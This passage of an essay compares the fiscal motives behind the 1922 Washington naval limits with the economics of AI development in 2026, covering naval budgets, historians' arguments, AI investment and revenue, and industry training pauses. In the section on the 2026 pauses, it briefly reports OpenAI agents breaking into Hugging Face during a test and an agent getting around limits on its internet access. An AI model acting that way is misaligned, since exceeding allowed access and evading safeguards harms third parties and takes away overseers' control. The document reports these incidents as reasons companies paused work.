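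Some people who wanted to end war found the emphasis on money irritating. The American journalist Ida Tarbell, who covered the conference, complained that its agenda put arms limitation ahead of the disputes that led countries to arm. In *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise*, Tarbell (1922) asked whether the delegates were going to be "a kind of glorified international committee on tax reduction". Yet she thought lower military spending would help prevent war, though not by itself, because it would provide jobs, schools and better housing, which would give people's love of peace a chance to grow.

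Financial pressure may also have given governments a reason to seek limits, while revulsion against war may have reduced the political danger of accepting them. A finance minister can want naval cuts in any year, but colleagues who support him risk being accused of leaving the country undefended. The British government faced that accusation in 1909 and built more ships. After the war, ministers who supported cuts could describe them as a contribution to peace.

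This account fits Harding well. He could have asked Congress to slow the programme to save money, but that would have angered supporters of a big navy and got nothing from Britain or Japan. By proposing an international agreement, he could please both taxpayers and churches. If Britain and Japan had refused, he could have gone back to Congress with a stronger case for building. The account fits Britain less well, because resentment of taxes might have protected ministers who accepted limits even without a peace movement.

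Separating the two explanations would require a rich country that was tired of war, or an indebted one that was not. The United States in 1919 comes closest to the first, and it kept building warships. Japan in 1921 comes closest to the second, and it accepted limits, though its debt was much lighter than Britain's. Both cases favour the fiscal explanation, but the League complicates the American case, and Japan's leaders also wanted to stop the American naval programme.

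### What historians have argued

Raymond Buell, writing in 1922, and Harold and Margaret Sprout, writing in 1940, thought Britain could not afford to compete. They worked before the British government opened its Cabinet records, so they relied more on published finances and public statements. Buell exaggerated the disorder of the British budget. The Sprouts made a better argument, quoted by Gamble, that Britain's depressed economy could not support even nominal equality with the United States, and that a large British effort would only encourage the Americans to build more. Britain could have paid for its first four ships, but the danger of an American reply was real. Fanning also treats saving money as a principal reason for the conference in all three countries, but accepts that the United States could have afforded a naval race.

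Another group of historians stressed the Dominions and Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan. In 1935 the Canadian historian J. B. Brebner argued that Canada's prime minister, Arthur Meighen, had prevented the alliance's renewal at the Imperial Conference of 1921 and so helped bring about the meeting in Washington. The main evidence was the record of Meighen's warnings in London that renewal would damage relations with the United States. But Gamble found that on 30 May, before the Imperial Conference met, the British Cabinet had already decided to ask the American president to call a conference on the Pacific, and that it also meant to keep the alliance.

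Meighen had more influence over the money. Australia's prime minister, William Hughes, wanted the Dominions to share the cost of imperial defence according to their white populations. Jan Smuts of South Africa suggested using German reparations for ships. Meighen rejected both ideas, and without Canada the Australians would not contribute. So the Dominions did affect British policy, partly by leaving Britain to pay for imperial defence.

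The Anglo-Japanese alliance still helps explain why the powers met when they did. According to Fanning, Lord Lee warned the Americans that disarmament would be harder if Britain and Japan made a new alliance first. The Japanese worried about facing the US Navy without British support and did not want Britain and the United States to negotiate without them. These concerns gave each government a reason to attend, but did not require any of them to scrap ships.

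Other historians argue that Britain mainly wanted American friendship. John Vinson (1955) and Michael Fry (1972) emphasised British politicians who hoped the two countries would lead the world together. Gamble replies that Lee was the only minister who tried to build a naval policy on this hope, and that he had little political influence. Gamble's reply seems right about the decision to negotiate, but it may understate how much the absence of hostility mattered, since the same ministers would hardly have accepted equality with Germany.

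Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976) gives more weight to domestic politics. In his account, Lloyd George's first priority in the summer of 1921 was Ireland, and he used the conference to hold his coalition together while he dealt with it. Dingman traced the decisions in detail, and the timing is plausible. Gamble objects that unemployment, a coal strike and the failure of housing schemes also threatened the coalition, and that Lloyd George was unlikely to sacrifice the Royal Navy to save it. But conservative newspapers were demanding cuts in naval spending by then, so the sacrifice was probably less dangerous politically than Gamble suggests.

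Gamble argues that the Cabinet had lost faith in the battleship. He draws on Cabinet and Admiralty papers and on other historians' evidence that Andrew Bonar Law, Sir Eric Geddes and Sir Robert Horne took junior officers' criticisms of it seriously. Dingman took the opposite view, that the powers limited battleships because they still valued them. The negotiations support Dingman. Japan fought to keep the *Mutsu*, and Britain insisted on building two new battleships in return. Churchill had called the case for the capital ship "overwhelming" in February 1921 and wanted to build four a year. Doubts about the battleship probably made Lloyd George and some of his colleagues less willing to pay for it, but the government as a whole had not given up on it.

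In The National Interest, John Maurer combines several of these causes: the slump, domestic politics, fear of another arms race and the wish for a better strategic position. His evidence includes private remarks by leaders in all three countries, so his account is broader than those based mainly on British records. But he does not rank the causes, so it remains unclear which governments would have refused an agreement if one of them had been absent.

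### A verdict for each country

For Britain, the likely cost of an open-ended race was the main reason to want an agreement. The evidence is the early Treasury pressure, the private discussions of 1920 and the government's willingness to order four ships but not to plan for many more. Ministers would probably have kept building if Hughes had offered them second place, since they had refused to accept it just to save money. Revulsion against war made the agreement easier to defend at home, but it probably would not have produced one by itself, as Britain failed to persuade anyone to abolish the submarine, the weapon its public hated most.

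In the United States, cost and revulsion against war both mattered, and the evidence does not justify putting one far ahead of the other. The government could afford its ships, so the fiscal explanation is weaker there than in Britain or Japan. Falling revenue and complaints about taxes help explain why Congress turned against naval spending in 1920–21 rather than in 1919. The peace campaign better explains why the demand for savings became a nearly unanimous request for talks, and why Harding felt he had to make a generous offer. Once the talks began, strategy limited what the campaigners could achieve, and the American delegation kept its submarines.

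Japan is the clearest case for the fiscal explanation. It had suffered little in the war, and its peace movement was too weak to force the cabinet to accept limits. Even Katō, who had championed the eight-eight fleet, cited cost as a reason for the treaty, though he also wanted to stop American warship construction.

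## How much did the treaty save, and did restraint last once naval spending seemed useful?

In the year after the Washington Conference, naval or military spending fell by about a fifth in Britain, the United States and Japan. Falling prices account for much of the British reduction, and the Japanese government had begun cutting before the treaty existed. By 1925 Britain was planning to spend almost as much each year on cruisers and other smaller ships as it would have spent on the four capital ships it had given up. But the limits on capital ships outlasted the economy drive that had made them attractive. When the United States began building warships to create jobs in 1933, it stayed within its treaty limits. The limits ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States had.

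### The first year

The available figures do not measure quite the same thing. The American figure, from a US Treasury announcement in the Evening Star's *AMERICA'S FINANCES* (1923), combines the army and the navy, so some of the saving came from land forces, which the treaty did not limit. The British figures are the Navy Estimates, and the Japanese figures are the naval budgets.

| | Before the treaty | After the treaty | Fall |
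|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, navy | £82.5 million (1921–22) | £64.9 million (1922–23) | 21% |
| United States, army and navy (Evening Star) | $930 million (year to June 1922) | $725 million (year to June 1923) | 22% |
| Japan, navy (Warshipsresearch) | ¥499 million (1921–22) | ¥394 million (1922–23) | 21% |

Prices were also falling, especially in Britain, where the cost of living dropped by roughly a fifth between 1921 and 1922. The Navy Estimates fell by about the same proportion, so by that measure the navy's budget could buy nearly as much after the treaty as before it. But the cost of living reflects the prices of food, rent and clothing rather than steel, oil and sailors' pay. Leo Amery had attributed about £6 million of the savings to lower prices and wages and to the end of war costs. Without that sum, the Estimates fell by £11.6 million, or 14 per cent. American consumer prices fell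 by only about 6 per cent and Japanese prices by less, so most of the reduction in those two countries was real.

The treaty did not cause all of the Japanese cut. The first estimate for the navy in 1922–23 was ¥479 million, already ¥20 million below the 1921–22 budget. The government, unsure of its revenue, cut the estimate further before the main powers had settled the capital-ship terms, though ministers may have been counting on Hughes's proposal.

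Larger Japanese savings came later. The 1924 budget gave the navy about ¥238 million, less than half of what it had received in 1921–22. In April 1925 William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that the Japanese navy was taking about 15 per cent of national expenditure, compared with 7 per cent for the British navy (Hansard, 1925). The Japanese share had been 32 per cent in 1921–22. Some of this fall would probably have happened without the treaty, because the government had to pay for rebuilding after the earthquake of September 1923 destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama.

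In the United States, Congress saved money by using funds it had already appropriated. The previous naval act had provided more than $90 million for new ships. Senator Miles Poindexter told the Senate on 15 June 1922 that about $44 million of this would still be unspent at the end of the month, according to the Congressional Record. His committee wanted to add only $10 million. The combined $54 million would pay for work on ships the treaty let the Navy keep, including the last battleships, ten cruisers and 42 submarines. The Navy had spent roughly the same amount on new construction the year before, so new appropriations fell by more than the immediate reduction in shipbuilding.

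Congress also wanted fewer sailors. A year earlier, the House had voted for 100,000 enlisted men and the Senate for 120,000. This time the House committee proposed 67,000, and the full House raised this to 86,000 after a long debate. But a new pay law added about $20 million to the bill, twice as much as the new money for ships.

### The cost of stopping

Britain spent some of the money it saved on ships on pensions and compensation for the 20,000 officers and men it dismissed. These payments came to around £150 a man in 1922–23 and used up more than a quarter of the £11.1 million saved on the four ships. The Spectator reported that Lord Lee, then First Lord, had announced that the dockyards would also discharge more than 10,000 workers. They lost their jobs during a slump, and any unemployment benefit they received came from outside the naval budget.

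Britain may also have had to compensate the firms that had won the four contracts. Austen Chamberlain's breakdown of the Estimates had no separate entry for such payments, so the £11.1 million may overstate the net saving. Lee warned that the economies were justified only if every signatory ratified the treaty promptly. The powers did not complete ratification until August 1923, so Britain dismissed many of these men before the treaty's limits took effect.

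Japan had accepted naval limits partly to ease its finances, but it borrowed to pay gratuities to the officers and men discharged because of the reductions. Bridgeman said that, as far as he knew, these gratuities and a special war fund were the only Japanese naval spending paid for by loans. The gratuities were a temporary expense, whereas crews for a larger fleet would have needed paying every year.

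Turning unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers saved the hulls but was expensive. At the Senate committee's limit of $40 million per ship, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* would each cost slightly more than a new British capital ship. Japan planned to convert the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*, but the 1923 earthquake damaged the *Amagi* beyond repair, so the navy converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. Japan got much less for its money from the *Kaga*'s sister ship, the *Tosa*. Its builders launched the hull in December 1921, during the conference, and the navy sank it in February 1925.

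### Savings over several years

The saving was spread over several annual budgets, because each capital ship took years to build. Britain avoided spending £38 million on four ships but built two smaller battleships under the treaty. At the same price per ton, these would have cost about £15.5 million, leaving a saving of about £22.5 million before deducting compensation and pensions.

The American saving was larger but less certain. Finishing the fifteen ships would have cost between $220 million and $660 million. If the two carriers cost $80 million, the United States saved between $140 million and $580 million, minus the small amount needed to finish the battleships it kept. Some of the $80 million may have paid for work done before the conversion, which would make the saving greater.

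Japan avoided spending most of the estimated ¥1,060 million that fourteen ships would have cost. It would probably have delayed or abandoned some of them anyway, so the treaty itself saved less than that. None of these estimates includes the cost of a further round of building, which the treaty also prevented.

### The money moved to cruisers

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so governments soon began spending on them some of what they had saved on capital ships. In 1924 the US House of Representatives passed a bill for eight cruisers and major repairs to six battleships, including converting them to burn oil. The bill would cost about $150 million, according to TIME magazine, slightly more than the lowest estimate of US savings on capital ships. Senators expected stubborn opposition, but nobody objected when the clerk read out the title. The bill then stalled and became law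 only in December. Congress still had to vote the money to build the ships.

The British programme of 1925 was larger. An Admiralty minister told the Commons on 29 July that the new cruisers, destroyers and other vessels would cost £58 million, including their guns and torpedoes (Hansard, 1925). Spread over five years, this was £11.6 million a year, almost exactly what the Admiralty had set aside for the four capital ships in its provisional budget for 1922–23.

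The government made the first payment look small by asking Parliament for only a token £100. The Admiralty promised to find the other £527,000 needed that year by saving on crews, food and oil and by hiring out its tankers. The minister admitted that his department had had only 48 hours to work out these savings, and he could not yet say how much the new ships would cost to run.

Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, objected that the government had recently claimed it could not find a quarter of this sum to improve pensions. He saw no danger of a naval war within ten years, which was much the same assumption as the Ten Year Rule, though the rule had not stopped the programme. He said Britain already had 49 modern cruisers, while Japan, the next strongest power in such ships, had 18. MacDonald's own government had ordered five cruisers the year before, when the Admiralty had asked for eight.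 He accepted that a minister could consider jobs when ordering ships, but thought it very bad policy to build them for that reason alone.

Not all of the £58 million was a consequence of the treaty, because Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade and would have had to replace old ones anyway. But the programme is evidence that the government was willing to pay for warships again once it was under less financial pressure. The wish to save money had helped produce a treaty on capital ships, but it did little to limit cruiser building without a treaty on cruisers.

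American spending stayed low for longer. The US Treasury expected a surplus of $310 million for the year to June 1923, enough to have continued work on several of the abandoned ships. Yet a decade later, as Carroll (2024) points out in *Ship Shaping*, the Navy was still below its treaty limits in many types of ship. Spending on running and maintaining the fleet did not approach its 1922 level of $192 million until 1933.

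### Warships as public works

By the early 1930s the shortage of naval orders had become an argument for building ships. Only six of the 54 American shipyards opened to meet wartime demand remained active between the wars. The Depression then destroyed most of the demand for merchant ships. In 1932 some naval officers suggested shipbuilding as unemployment relief, but President Herbert Hoover's administration rejected the idea.

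Hoover's successor, Franklin Roosevelt, accepted it. *Executive Order 6174* (Roosevelt, 1933), issued on 16 June 1933, allowed the Navy to use up to $238 million of public-works money for ships that conformed to the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which had extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A later allocation added $40 million. The original sum was more than four times the $54 million that Poindexter's committee had planned for construction in 1922.

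The money paid for 32 vessels, none of them battleships. Living New Deal's *U.S. Armed Forces and National Defense Industries* lists two aircraft carriers, four cruisers, twenty destroyers, four submarines and two gunboats. Carroll gives 22 destroyers, probably because he includes the gunboats.

Warships were an expensive way to create jobs. *Prompt Action in Naval Shipbuilding Will Stimulate Merchant Construction*, a trade article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, cited estimates that the Navy's $238 million programme would employ 50,000 people for three years, half of them in shipyards. That comes to about $1,600 for each year of work. TIME's *Industry Supreme Effort* reported that the government expected public works in general to create one job for every $1,000. If those jobs were meant to last a year, the same money would have employed considerably more people on ordinary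 projects.

Supporters of the programme wanted the ships as well as the jobs. Carl Vinson, who became chairman of the House naval committee, had long favoured a larger fleet. In December 1932 he urged Roosevelt to treat shipbuilding as public works and to build the Navy up to its treaty limits. Rear Admiral Emory Land, the Navy's chief constructor, feared that east coast yards would close and lose their skilled workers. He later claimed in a memoir that he and his allies had got the words "ships and aircraft" into the public-works legislation. Land was describing his own achievements, but Carroll also credits the Navy's friends in Congress with much of the plan. They persuaded Roosevelt to commit the money before his budget director, Lewis Douglas, could intervene.

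The slump of 1920–21 helped persuade governments to stop building warships, while the much deeper slump of the 1930s gave the American government a reason to order them. The belief that a government should cut spending when revenue fell had weakened but not disappeared. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 authorised the Navy to build up to its treaty limits but provided no money. Douglas, who wanted a balanced budget, opposed extra funding for the ships, and Roosevelt eventually sided with him.

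Roosevelt also worried about looking like a warmonger. The Senate was about to investigate whether arms manufacturers had helped cause the First World War, and in a 1936 poll 82 per cent of Americans supported a ban on making war material for private profit. Hostility to the arms trade had therefore outlasted the economy drive of the early 1920s. It made Roosevelt cautious in public but did not stop him from ordering ships, especially when he could describe them as unemployment relief.

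### Takahashi's deficits

Takahashi Korekiyo, who had argued for frugality in 1921, returned as Japan's finance minister in December 1931, three months after the army began its conquest of Manchuria. He took Japan off the gold standard and sold government bonds to the Bank of Japan to finance a large deficit. He wanted to revive the economy, partly through public works in poor farming districts, but he also had to pay for the war in Manchuria and for rearmament. Army and navy spending roughly doubled, from about ¥450 million in 1931–32 to more than ¥900 million in 1934–35.

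These deficits let Japan expand its navy without first raising the taxes to pay for it, which removed the financial obstacle that had worried Katō Tomosaburō in 1921. But Takahashi did not want to borrow for armaments indefinitely. Once the economy had recovered, he tried to hold down the services' budgets, and in February 1936 rebellious army officers murdered him. Military spending kept rising after the economic case for it had weakened, so the armed forces evidently wanted the weapons for their own sake.

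### Jobs and threats

The new view of public spending weakened restraint less than the threats from Japan and Germany did. In the United States, it ended a period in which the Navy had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed. It did not lead Roosevelt to exceed the limits, and he still hoped a conference in 1935 would extend them. Apart from two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain, neither Britain nor the United States laid one down until 1937. By then Japan had withdrawn from the treaty system after demanding equality with the two larger navies.

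Britain began responding to the threats while money was still short. According to Gibbs, the Cabinet cancelled the Ten Year Rule in 1932, soon after the economic crisis of 1929–31, amid concerns about Germany and the Far East. If finance had been the main influence, we would expect the government to have kept the rule until its budget improved. An official committee began examining the gaps in Britain's defences in November 1933. But the Treasury was still limiting the pace of rearmament in 1937–39.

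Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, attributes the system's weakness partly to the naval powers and kinds of weapon it did not cover. Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, and in 1935 it reached a separate naval agreement with Britain. A balanced budget in London or Washington could not have bound Germany to the original limits or persuaded Japan to keep accepting an inferior fleet.

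The two causes are partly connected. American ships ordered partly to create jobs added to the fleet that Japan expected to face, and deficit spending made it easier for Japan to build ships in response. But Japan's naval officers had objected to the 60 per cent ratio in 1921, long before either government used deficits to pay for warships. Borrowing allowed Japan to act on that objection, and the conquest of Manchuria and the growing power of the armed forces made its government more willing to do so.

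## Does the budget argument for restraint apply to AI, where spending is expected to pay?

The budget argument for restraint mostly fails for AI. In 1921 governments were paying for battleships that earned nothing, so agreeing to stop saved them money. Private companies pay for most AI development and expect to sell the results at a profit, which a halt would cost them. Cost could still encourage restraint where companies build new systems only to keep up with one another. But the AI companies that paused work in 2026 did so because of danger, and none of their pauses was nearly as long as the ten-year halt agreed in 1922.

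### What made stopping cheap in 1921

Financial pressure could lead to naval limits because three conditions held:

- The government that paid for the ships could also stop them.
- The ships earned no revenue.
- A mutual halt saved money at once.

Governments controlled battleship building because they ordered the ships and voted the money. In AI, four American companies do much of the building: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their data centres hold the specialised computers on which developers train AI models and run them for customers. To stop this work, a government would have to pass a law or issue an order, and it would save little public money.

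Each company can stop its own work but not its rivals', and competition law restricts agreements between companies to limit output. Some companies have more freedom than others to give up profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Its founders also control just over half the votes on most shareholder matters. Military AI is closer to the battleship, because the government buys it and a finance ministry can object to the price.

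The owner of a data centre, unlike the buyer of a battleship, can hope to repay the debt from sales. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

A halt in AI would also save money more slowly than the halt in shipbuilding did, because developers book computing capacity years in advance. Anthropic has made agreements worth up to $807 billion over about a decade, according to a *New York Times* count cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Some of these agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would probably still have to pay for much of this capacity, though it could use the capacity to serve customers.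 Britain may have owed its shipbuilders compensation too, but only for four ships it had barely started.

### A numerical illustration

Suppose two rival countries each spend 10 on warships. Each side's new ships cancel out the other's, so neither becomes safer. If both stop, each saves 10 without becoming less safe.

Suppose two companies each spend 10 on a new AI model and earn 25 in sales from it. Each makes a profit of 15, so a mutual halt costs each company 15. The halt is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 15 of expected harm for each company that stops. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing damage of 300 has an expected harm of 15.

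The result changes if the companies are mostly competing for the same customers. Suppose 20 of the 25 in sales comes from customers who would otherwise leave for the rival's new model. If neither company releases a new model, these customers have no reason to leave, so they keep paying for the existing ones. The halt then costs each company only 5 in sales and saves it 10 in spending.

| For each side | Warships | AI, all sales lost in a halt | AI, most sales kept in a halt |
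|---|---|---|---|
| Spending saved | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sales lost | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Gain or loss from a mutual halt | +10 | −15 | +5 |
| Expected harm needed to justify it | None | More than 15 | None |

The last column is the best case for applying the budget argument to AI, and some of what Anthropic tells investors supports it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), an AI newsletter writer, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A company in that position has to spend heavily just to keep its customers.

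Sales figures suggest the opposite. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, and for every $100 customers had spent the year before, they were now spending about $900. Anthropic could not have grown this fast just by keeping its existing business. Some of the growth would probably have continued with the existing models, but a halt would also have cost Anthropic new sales.

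The illustration also assumes that someone counts all the harm. Suppose the expected harm is 16, but the company would have to pay for only 4. The company still expects to be 11 better off by going ahead, even though the expected harm is greater than its profit. A government might want to stop the model, but the company would have no financial reason to.

### What AI cost and earned by December 2026

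After the first-quarter results of 2026, the *Financial Times* calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025 (reported by Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected the companies' later plans, which totalled between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. By October the top of the range had fallen to $740 billion, partly because Microsoft was waiting for other firms to deliver capacity. These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

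The figures for AI developers are less reliable. Those for OpenAI come mainly from unnamed people familiar with its finances, as Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the cash-burn forecast, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's half-year figures are from its prospectus, and companies do not normally have part-year accounts audited. The investment and cash totals for the first nine months come from the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

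| | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest investors, planned investment in 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts (Fitzgerald) |
| The same four, investment from January to September | $497 billion | Company results, unaudited |
| The same four, cash from operations from January to September | $498 billion | Company results, unaudited |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2026 | $35 billion | Forecast, unnamed sources (Dina) |
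| OpenAI, cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | Forecast, unnamed sources (Dina) |
| OpenAI, operating loss from July to September | $13.5 billion | Press report, unaudited (Dina) |
| Anthropic, revenue from January to June | $16.3 billion | Prospectus, unaudited (The Indian Express) |
| Anthropic, revenue from July to September | $16.8 billion | Press report, unaudited (Mowshowitz) |
| Anthropic, operating loss from July to September | $0.6 billion | Press report, unaudited (Dina) |

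A company's cash burn is the cash it spends beyond what it takes in. If OpenAI collects its $35 billion of revenue in cash and burns $45 billion, it will spend about $80 billion in 2026, or about $2.30 for every dollar of sales.

Over nine months, the four large investors spent almost all the cash from their operations on new equipment and buildings. In the same months a year earlier, they had $144 billion left after such spending. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. Shareholders are now funding the AI race somewhat as taxpayers funded battleships, but they hope to make a profit.

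### Expected and realised profit

Most of that profit is still a forecast. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, but still expects to burn another $40 billion that year. In a July presentation, it forecast that its spending would exceed its income by $278 billion between 2026 and 2030.

Anthropic is closer to making money. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters covered by the prospectus, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). It returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of an 11 per cent profit margin for that quarter, but this figure was adjusted, most likely to exclude the shares Anthropic gives its employees as pay. The $80.7 billion net loss in the prospectus is a poor measure of how the business is performing, because most of it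 came from a rise in the value of securities that investors could convert into shares.

The large technology companies are profitable, but their profits do not prove that AI is paying for itself. According to LaC News24, seven of them, including Apple and Broadcom, made a combined net profit of $142 billion in the third quarter, 21 per cent more than a year earlier. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use, so a company's profits can rise while its cash falls. In the same quarter Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

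OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $55 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 11 per cent of what the four large companies invested. This comparison leaves out other AI sales, including much of Amazon's cloud business, which grew by 39 per cent in a year to $46 billion in the third quarter. A data centre also has several years to earn back its cost. Still, sales will have to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay.

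Customers will also need to find AI worth buying. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that only 37 per cent of companies surveyed reported any effect from AI on their earnings before interest and taxes. Yet 40 per cent of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Companies may buy AI before it improves their earnings, or because they fear falling behind, but they are unlikely to increase their spending indefinitely without a return.

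Doubts about future profits weaken the financial case against a halt. If the companies in the illustration had an even chance of selling 25 or nothing, their expected sales would be 12.5 and their expected profit only 2.5. A much smaller danger would then justify stopping. But investors choose what to fund based on expected profit, and in late 2026 many were still optimistic. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such sale on record. The sale raised $81 billion according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and more than $100 billion according to Dina.

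### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work after its systems behaved dangerously. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of the later training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

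OpenAI began a wider pause in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). It set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

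No reliable figure exists for what these pauses cost. OpenAI lost any sales it would have made from the shelved model, and it presumably still had to pay for computers it had reserved. It has nevertheless raised its 2026 revenue forecast by 16 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), although the forecast might have been higher without the pauses.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). It would also help protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the decision, according to the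 passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month and given theft as the main concern. It warned them such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

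Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. If all of this growth depended on new models, a six-week delay would reduce later revenue by roughly $2.4 billion a quarter until the company caught up. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but it could be too low if important customers left for a rival.

Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company released two new models on 9 November as planned. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was simply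 moving between stages of its usual cycle. A false claim in a prospectus would carry legal risks, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but the length of the delay is hard to check.

Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Even this was a temporary delay in releasing a finished product.

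### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He suggested that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the speed of development together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

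In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how quickly companies can use AI to build more powerful AI. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as an experiment. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

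His argument is about danger and rivalry, and he accepts that restraint costs money. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might build it first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely.

Only the first of these reasons would disappear if every country stopped together. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. An AI company that expects large profits and benefits might refuse to stop even if all its rivals agreed, whereas Katō Tomosaburō could gladly give up his battleships once the Americans gave up theirs.

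Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei's measures are far too small. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the expected harm outweighs years of lost sales. Amodei is prepared to lose weeks or months, which suggests he puts the harm lower, the benefits higher, or both.

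President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI, and in September he promised never to "stifle" it (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). But he and six technology companies did sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Harding could present naval limits to voters as a way to save tax money. Trump could not offer them a comparable saving from limiting AI, and a fall in investment might hurt the wider economy. His position may matter less after a new Congress meets in January. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing in Washington.

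### Did battleships really earn nothing?

Battleships were profitable to build, so shipyards, steelmakers and gun manufacturers all had reason to oppose the treaty. Naval orders also provided jobs. The contrast with AI might therefore seem overstated.

But these companies' profits came from the government's budget, so they gave a finance minister no reason to keep building. The shipyards could lobby for orders, but they could not have continued once the government stopped paying. AI companies can keep building with their own money and their investors', whatever the government prefers to spend. Their suppliers can also help finance them. Finance.ua reports that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to raise $95 billion.

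Navies were also supposed to protect trade, which would give a warship an indirect economic return. But this benefit came largely from being stronger than a rival, so Britain did not lose it when the American fleet shrank as well. Britain refused to limit the number of cruisers, its main protection for merchant ships. This suggests that governments were less willing to limit ships they considered economically useful, which supports the comparison with AI.

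### Would a shortage of money lead to an agreement?

AI may also become less profitable than its investors hope. Shares in the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion after the third-quarter results, and Alphabet's fell by 13 per cent. Investors had begun to doubt whether spending on data centres would bring quick returns, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Interest rates were also rising. OpenAI blamed part of its higher spending on hardware prices, and a shortage of electricity or chips could raise costs further.

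Companies can respond to these pressures without an agreement. If investors stop lending, a company can cancel a data centre or postpone a model, and resume when money becomes available. Japan could have delayed its battleships in the same way, but it needed a treaty to stop the United States from building its own.

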